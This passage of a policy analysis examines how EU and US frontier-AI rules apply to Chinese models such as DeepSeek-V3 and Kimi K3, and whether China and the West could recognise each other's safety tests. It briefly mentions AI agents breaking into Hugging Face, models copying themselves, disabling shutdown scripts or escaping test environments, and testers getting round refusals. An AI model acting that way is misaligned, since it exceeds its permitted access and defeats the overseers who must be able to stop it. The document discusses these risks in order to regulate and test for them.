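The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. For a language model, a common estimate is:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to adjust its parameters afterwards.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

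6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

The compute estimate counts only active parameters because DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The guidelines' formula uses total parameters because it is written for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Using DeepSeek-V3's total would give almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eighteen times too high.

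#### What a newer model would need

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but the calculation depends on how many are active and how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. The table shows how many active parameters a model would need to reach each threshold.

| Training tokens | Active parameters for 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Active parameters for 10^26 FLOP (US states) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion | 113 billion | 1,126 billion |
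| 30 trillion | 56 billion | 556 billion |
| 45 trillion | 37 billion | 370 billion |
| 60 trillion | 28 billion | 278 billion |

A model of Kimi K3's size trained on 30 trillion tokens would pass the EU compute threshold with 2 per cent of its parameters active and the American one with about 20 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3's share, about 5.5 per cent, training would take around 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what Moonshot used. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest released Chinese models, so those models are probably above the EU threshold.

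Officials can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half the top speed given in the guidelines, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 of these chips would need 23 days to reach that total and almost eight months to reach 10^26.

#### What a developer has to count

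The formula covers only the main training run. Developers must also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data they threw away. They can leave out the computing used for safety tests, for failed experiments and for training another model that theirs learned from. Their estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent.

The last of those exclusions matters because American lawmakers accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models through distillation. A distilled model could come close to the frontier while its own training compute stayed below the threshold.

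The Commission also treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of V3, so the two would apparently count as one model, and their compute would be added together.

This also affects the deadline. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, and the extension covers a model's entire lifecycle. DeepSeek could claim it for V3 and R1, and perhaps for later versions built on the same training run. Moonshot can't claim it for Kimi K3 unless K3 was developed from a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025.

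### Notification and designation

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the duty can arise before training begins.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk because the model is not among the most advanced. A Chinese company might say that its model trails those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. Moonshot would have some trouble arguing that Kimi K3 is not among the most advanced models, because it overtook an Anthropic model on a prominent coding leaderboard.

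The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. The EU rules can therefore apply to a capable distilled model, or a very efficient one, even if its compute was low.

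The Commission may already be collecting relevant evidence through tests of Chinese models, though these tests don't amount to a designation procedure. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying Politico, reported in October 2026 that the EU's Joint Research Centre was comparing the capabilities and risks of Chinese open-weight models with those of American and European ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing several Chinese models. The research centre ran the models on its own computers and hadn't negotiated special access with the developers, whereas ENISA had obtained access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

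### Chinese companies' dealings with the AI Office

No Chinese company had signed the Code of Practice by 9 September 2026, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Chinese developers, like Meta, must therefore show the AI Office that their own measures are adequate.

DeepSeek could cite its December policy, because the policy covers much the same risks as the Code. Gaps would remain, notably on independent external evaluation.

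It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a model, because one could have done so without outsiders hearing of it.

Some Chinese companies have received formal questions. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests for information under the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

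Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports that she said about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty received the questions on copyright and data. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and Virkkunen's published remarks don't make clear which questions the Chinese companies received.

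That uncertainty matters because a safety question would suggest that the Commission regards a Chinese model as one of the most advanced, while a question about training data could go to the developer of a fairly modest open model. The open-source exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary of training data.

The requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for a misleading or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Arab48 stresses that a request doesn't establish a breach.

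### Why the American state laws don't yet apply

California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 FLOP test and, for most duties, the $500 million revenue test. METR notes that the revenue test applies to the previous calendar year.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance easily pass the revenue test, since each takes in at least tens of billions of dollars a year. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are much smaller, and it is less clear whether any of them passes. SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so DeepSeek's total might include that of High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of.

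For now, a developer's revenue makes no difference, because the largest released Chinese models have used only about a fifth of the compute needed for the laws to apply. If a large company such as Alibaba started a big enough training run, it would become subject to the full California rules, provided the state had jurisdiction over it. A start-up below the revenue threshold would have only the basic duties. The laws also count models still in training, so a Chinese developer may have crossed the compute threshold without outsiders knowing.

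The laws differ in the connection they require with the state.

| Law | Connection with the state | Effect on a Chinese developer above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The definition of a developer names no place | Unclear if it has no business in California |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Probably covered if it offers a service there; less clear if it only publishes weights |
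| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement needed to operate a frontier model in Illinois | Must file if it runs a service there; less clear if others run its weights |

Lawyers may read the California law as covering only companies that develop models in the state. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* addresses its advice to companies "developing foundation AI models in California", although the definition it quotes has no such limit. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and doing so against a Chinese developer would require a court with jurisdiction over it. American courts generally require some deliberate dealings with the state, such as selling a service to people there. An office or paying customers in California would be much stronger evidence of such dealings than a file on a public website.

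American companies use Chinese models. Besides Anysphere, Airbnb runs Alibaba models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. But when an American company downloads the weights and runs them itself, the Chinese developer can argue that it operates nothing in the state.

### What Western authorities could do in practice

The EU can fine a provider, require it to reduce a risk or order it to recall a model. A small Chinese developer with no European office, staff or bank account could ignore all three, at least for a while. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce a European regulator's fine.

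A recall would also come too late for weights that people have already copied. An order before release would do more good, but it depends on the developer complying with its duty to notify the Commission of the model early.

Large companies have more reason to comply. ByteDance owns TikTok and Alibaba owns AliExpress, which both have customers and staff in Europe. The maximum fine also depends on turnover. A company with worldwide turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion under the 3 per cent limit. For a start-up with turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the €15 million maximum would apply instead.

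European customers may have more influence on the start-ups than fines do. A business that builds a product on a Chinese model needs to know the model's limits to meet its own duties under the Act. If the developer withholds information it owes, the customer can complain to the AI Office or choose another supplier. A Chinese developer that wants contracts with European banks or manufacturers may therefore appoint a representative and write the documents even if it doubts the Commission could collect a fine.

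But customers also want cheap and capable models. In October a leading German technology company said it was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models, LB.ua reported. Forcing such models off the market would hurt European businesses as well as Chinese developers, so the Commission may hesitate to do it.

Beijing could stop Chinese models from being released abroad. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* describes a Chinese expert panel's May 2026 proposal to keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or not release them publicly. The developer of a model that never left China would have few or no duties in Europe. China's October draft is looser and would automatically license open releases, so the EU rules remain relevant to those releases.

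American lawmakers have proposed restricting users instead. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in high-risk critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The government can enforce such bans without a Chinese company's cooperation because it controls its own purchases. The bans would protect the agencies concerned but would not require Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

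## Whether the Chinese regime could support mutual recognition

A Chinese developer that offers a frontier model in Europe has to satisfy the AI Office, even if the CAC has already accepted its filing. An American company launching a chatbot in mainland China would also have to file with the CAC, even if it had published safety reports in California. Mutual recognition would remove some of this duplication, because each jurisdiction would accept the other's safety checks as meeting its own requirements. China does not appear to have such an arrangement for frontier models with any Western government.

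Mutual recognition could benefit governments as well as developers. People all over the world run Chinese open-weight models, so Western governments gain if Chinese developers test them well. But a government that relies on a foreign check gives up some control and needs good reasons to trust whoever did it.

### Three forms of recognition

A government can accept a foreign test result, a foreign certificate, or a foreign set of rules as a whole. Other industries have examples of all three.

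**Test results.** Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had a system for accepting one another's safety data on chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows agreed test methods and quality rules, regulators in the other countries must accept its data, but they still decide for themselves whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. National inspectors check the laboratories, and teams from other countries review the inspectors. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system.

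The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005 and added detailed procedures in 2017. When one country wants to import the other's aircraft, its aviation authority starts from the existing certificate and checks selected points instead of repeating the whole certification. This can still take years. The EU has had an aviation agreement with China since 2020, but in 2025 its regulator had still not approved the C919 airliner, which China certified in 2022.

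The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. The Commission can do this alone, and the other country doesn't have to recognise the EU's rules in return. The EU's highest court struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American intelligence agencies' access to the data.

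Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to offer a new model in Europe. If the AI Office accepted Chinese test results, it could use a Chinese laboratory's measurement of the model's hacking ability, but would decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. If the Office accepted Chinese certification, it would start from a Chinese finding that the model was safe enough and check only the doubtful points. If the EU declared the Chinese regime equivalent, a developer that complied with Chinese law would need no separate assessment under Article 55.

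All three forms depend on much the same conditions:

- both sides' checks cover the same risks
- the tests are similar enough for officials to compare the results
- the testers are competent and independent of the company
- each side has enough access to verify the other's work
- either side can withdraw if it loses trust

### How far China and the West meet the conditions

The ratings in the table are judgements, and they concern catastrophic-capability risk only.

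| Condition | Among the Western regimes | Between China and the West |
|---|---|---|
| Same risks | Mostly met | Partly met: Chinese guidance covers them, but the required tests don't |
| Comparable tests | Partly met | Unmet in regulation, partly met in research |
| Competent and independent testers | Partly met | Partly met on competence, largely unmet on independence |
| Access to verify | Partly met | Partly met for open weights, unmet for the most sensitive closed models |
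| Withdrawal | Met for hosted models, unmet for published weights | The same |

#### The same risks

TC260's framework covers much the same catastrophic risks as the EU Code, but the tests that Chinese companies must run deal with content. A European official could learn a good deal about a model's biases from a completed filing, but nothing about its knowledge of virology. No Western frontier law requires a test for subversive content, so the CAC could hardly accept a Western safety report in place of the filing.

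An agreement would therefore have to cover only catastrophic-capability risk and leave content rules to each country. Trade agreements already divide subjects this way. The EU and the United States signed a recognition agreement in 1998 with separate annexes for different sectors, such as telecommunications equipment and medicines.

#### Comparable tests

Two honest laboratories can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a simulated break-in each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). The tools given to the model, the language of the test and the testers' efforts to get round refusals can affect the result as much.

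Western governments have this problem among themselves. Their AI safety institutes ran joint tests in 2024 and 2025 and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. Western laws also largely let companies choose their tests, so there is no single Western test for China to match. In China, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have published capability tests, but regulators don't require developers to use them.

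#### Competent and independent testers

CAICT belongs to MIIT, which also promotes the AI industry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and develops its own models. State ties don't automatically disqualify them, since aviation authorities are government bodies too. It is less clear whether they could publish a damaging result about an important Chinese company.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese testers can be candid. Concordia AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models posed less risk than several Chinese model families. But Concordia is not a regulator, and no Chinese official had to act on its findings.

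Chinese officials could raise similar doubts about the main American tester. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also decides what chips China may buy. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them behind American ones in performance and security. The evaluation may have been accurate, but Beijing would have reason to question whether the center was neutral.

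#### Access to verify

Open weights make verification easier because a European laboratory can download a Chinese model and repeat a Chinese test without asking anyone. The EU's Joint Research Centre has begun running its own tests on downloaded Chinese models. Testing closed or unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation, and sometimes a government's permission.

Both governments have moved to restrict foreign access to the models that most need checking. Washington's June directive barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos, so Chinese testers could not have confirmed American results. China's draft export rules would prohibit exporting some AI with strong hacking abilities, which could keep foreign laboratories from obtaining those models' weights.

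#### Withdrawal

China has withdrawn trust in an American safety check before. On 11 March 2019, after two fatal crashes, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, two days before the American authority that had certified the aircraft did so. A government that lost confidence in a foreign test could also take a hosted AI model offline, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so mistakenly accepting a test of an open model may be irreversible.

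### No formal recognition among Western regimes

Western regimes don't formally recognise one another's frontier checks either. OpenAI must deal with the AI Office in Europe and publish its framework and reports in California, and from January it will need a disclosure statement in New York. It can reuse much of the text, but each authority makes its own judgement.

Parts of the Western laws come close to recognition. Under the EU AI Act, assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU can check high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, but the provision doesn't cover general-purpose models. California may let a developer meet its incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. There is no such federal rule yet, and the provision doesn't mention foreign rules.

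In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They shared methods and findings, but their work did not replace any legal check. China would therefore be asking for mutual recognition that close allies have not yet arranged with one another.

### The case for trying

China and the West increasingly describe the same dangers in the same words. DeepSeek's policy, for example, lists nearly the same risks as the EU Code. Negotiators could start from a common list of subjects, though shared wording doesn't make the tests equivalent.

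Scientists have gone further than governments. The Singapore Consensus, whose first edition appeared in May 2025 after a meeting of researchers from China, the United States and other countries, sets out research priorities for AI safety. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Risk assessment includes methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, so the document gives Chinese and Western testers an agreed research agenda, though it doesn't commit any government to use the results.

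A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. A regulator would also need an agreed way to tell that a model is about to cross one of these lines, which is harder to settle than the lines themselves.

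Europe also has a practical reason to consider mutual recognition. The AI Office would find it hard to inspect a small Chinese developer that has no staff in the EU. Reliable test results from a laboratory in China would help the office, even if it still made every decision about risk itself.

### Secrecy, export controls and the American lead

Governments are unlikely to exchange their best cyber and biological tests. A good cyber test may reveal which weaknesses a country's experts know about, and a good biological test may show which steps in making a weapon are hardest. If the questions leaked, developers could also train their models on them, which would make the results meaningless. Allies share some of this material under security agreements, but China and the United States treat each other as possible attackers.

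The dispute over chips makes trust harder to build. In September, Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks. These controls are a central Chinese grievance. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 4 December the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

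Chinese officials also suspect that Western calls for caution would preserve the American lead, and American officials have given them some reason to think so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, said "We must stay ahead" in an interview quoted in the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He also called Chinese models dangerous in the interview and said American laboratories had to remain at the frontier as a defence against them.

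The suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. An agreement to stop at today's level of capability would leave the United States ahead. A duty to test doesn't have that effect, and the American state laws currently burden American companies more, since no released Chinese model appears to reach the laws' compute threshold. But if Western laboratories wrote all the tests and Chinese models had to pass them to enter Western markets, Western governments could use the tests to keep competitors out. China would have more reason to accept tests that its own scientists had helped write.

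China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should have the central role in AI governance, though it also called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development. If Western allies started a recognition system and later invited China to join, the system could look like one of those groups.

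### CnAISDA and the safety institutes

China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. The British institute, by comparison, is a government body with its own budget and technical staff.

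CnAISDA can represent Chinese researchers abroad, compare test methods and draw on members that already evaluate models. It has no known power to set a pass mark, stop a release or make a company hand over a model. The British and American institutes also depend largely on companies' consent, but they have agreements with leading developers for access to models before release. CnAISDA has not announced comparable agreements with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

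The international network of AI safety institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China was not a founding member and does not appear to have joined since. Singapore could be a useful go-between, because it belongs to the network and hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus.

Only a government could sign a recognition agreement. In China, the CAC or MIIT would have to be involved because they have authority over companies. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress to consent to their other agreements with foreign powers. California therefore couldn't easily agree to recognise Chinese tests, and the federal government has no frontier safety law that such tests could satisfy. The EU is the only Western party with both binding frontier rules and clear authority to negotiate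 over them.

### The US–China talks

The main official talks are nevertheless between Washington and Beijing. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held another, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the September dialogue on the 24th, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, udn reports.

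At the Washington summit a few days later, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next round would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither account mentions either country accepting the other's safety checks.

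In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the incident channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious events.

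The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced little more on frontier testing. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

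Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement doesn't cover the testing of commercial models.

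It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. udn reported that both sides had scheduled it for 27 November as part of the trade talks. As of 4 December, neither government appeared to have given a public account of a meeting. The exchange may have taken place in private or been postponed. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Expectations were modest before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

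### Smaller steps

#### A common definition of serious incidents

The parties to an incident channel need to agree on what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Experts quoted by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's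 might not have unless the damage was severe.

The lower threshold seems better for preventing a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A call would be most useful before anyone knew how serious the damage was.

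A government can pass on a warning over a hotline only if it hears about the incident. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report incidents. China doesn't clearly require developers to report internal incidents. The American rules are state laws, and California's reports go to a state emergency office, which may, but need not, share them with the federal government. California's normal 15-day deadline would also be far too long for a hotline. Closing these domestic gaps would improve the hotline more than a carefully worded definition would.

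#### A shared test set

The two countries could agree on a small set of tests and run them on their own models. Loss of control would be the easiest subject to start with. Testing whether a model disables a shutdown script or escapes from a practice environment does not reveal how to make a pathogen or attack a real network. TC260 and Western laboratories have already described both behaviours, so neither side would have to recognise a new risk.

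Developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. To reduce this problem, the two sides could agree on the type of task and the scoring, while each kept its own versions secret. The results would be less comparable but harder to manipulate.

#### An exchange of test methods

Exchanging methods requires the least trust, because each government can try the other's ideas and reject those that don't work. It would also follow naturally from the incident channel. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

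Laboratories in other fields often test identical samples and compare results before anyone relies on their work. AI testers could do this with open weights. CAICT and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, could each test the same copy of Kimi K3, publish the number of attempts, the tools and how they treated refusals, and then look for the causes of any difference. Neither would need secret access or a treaty. If they could not get similar results from an identical model, it would be premature for them to accept each other's tests in place of their own.
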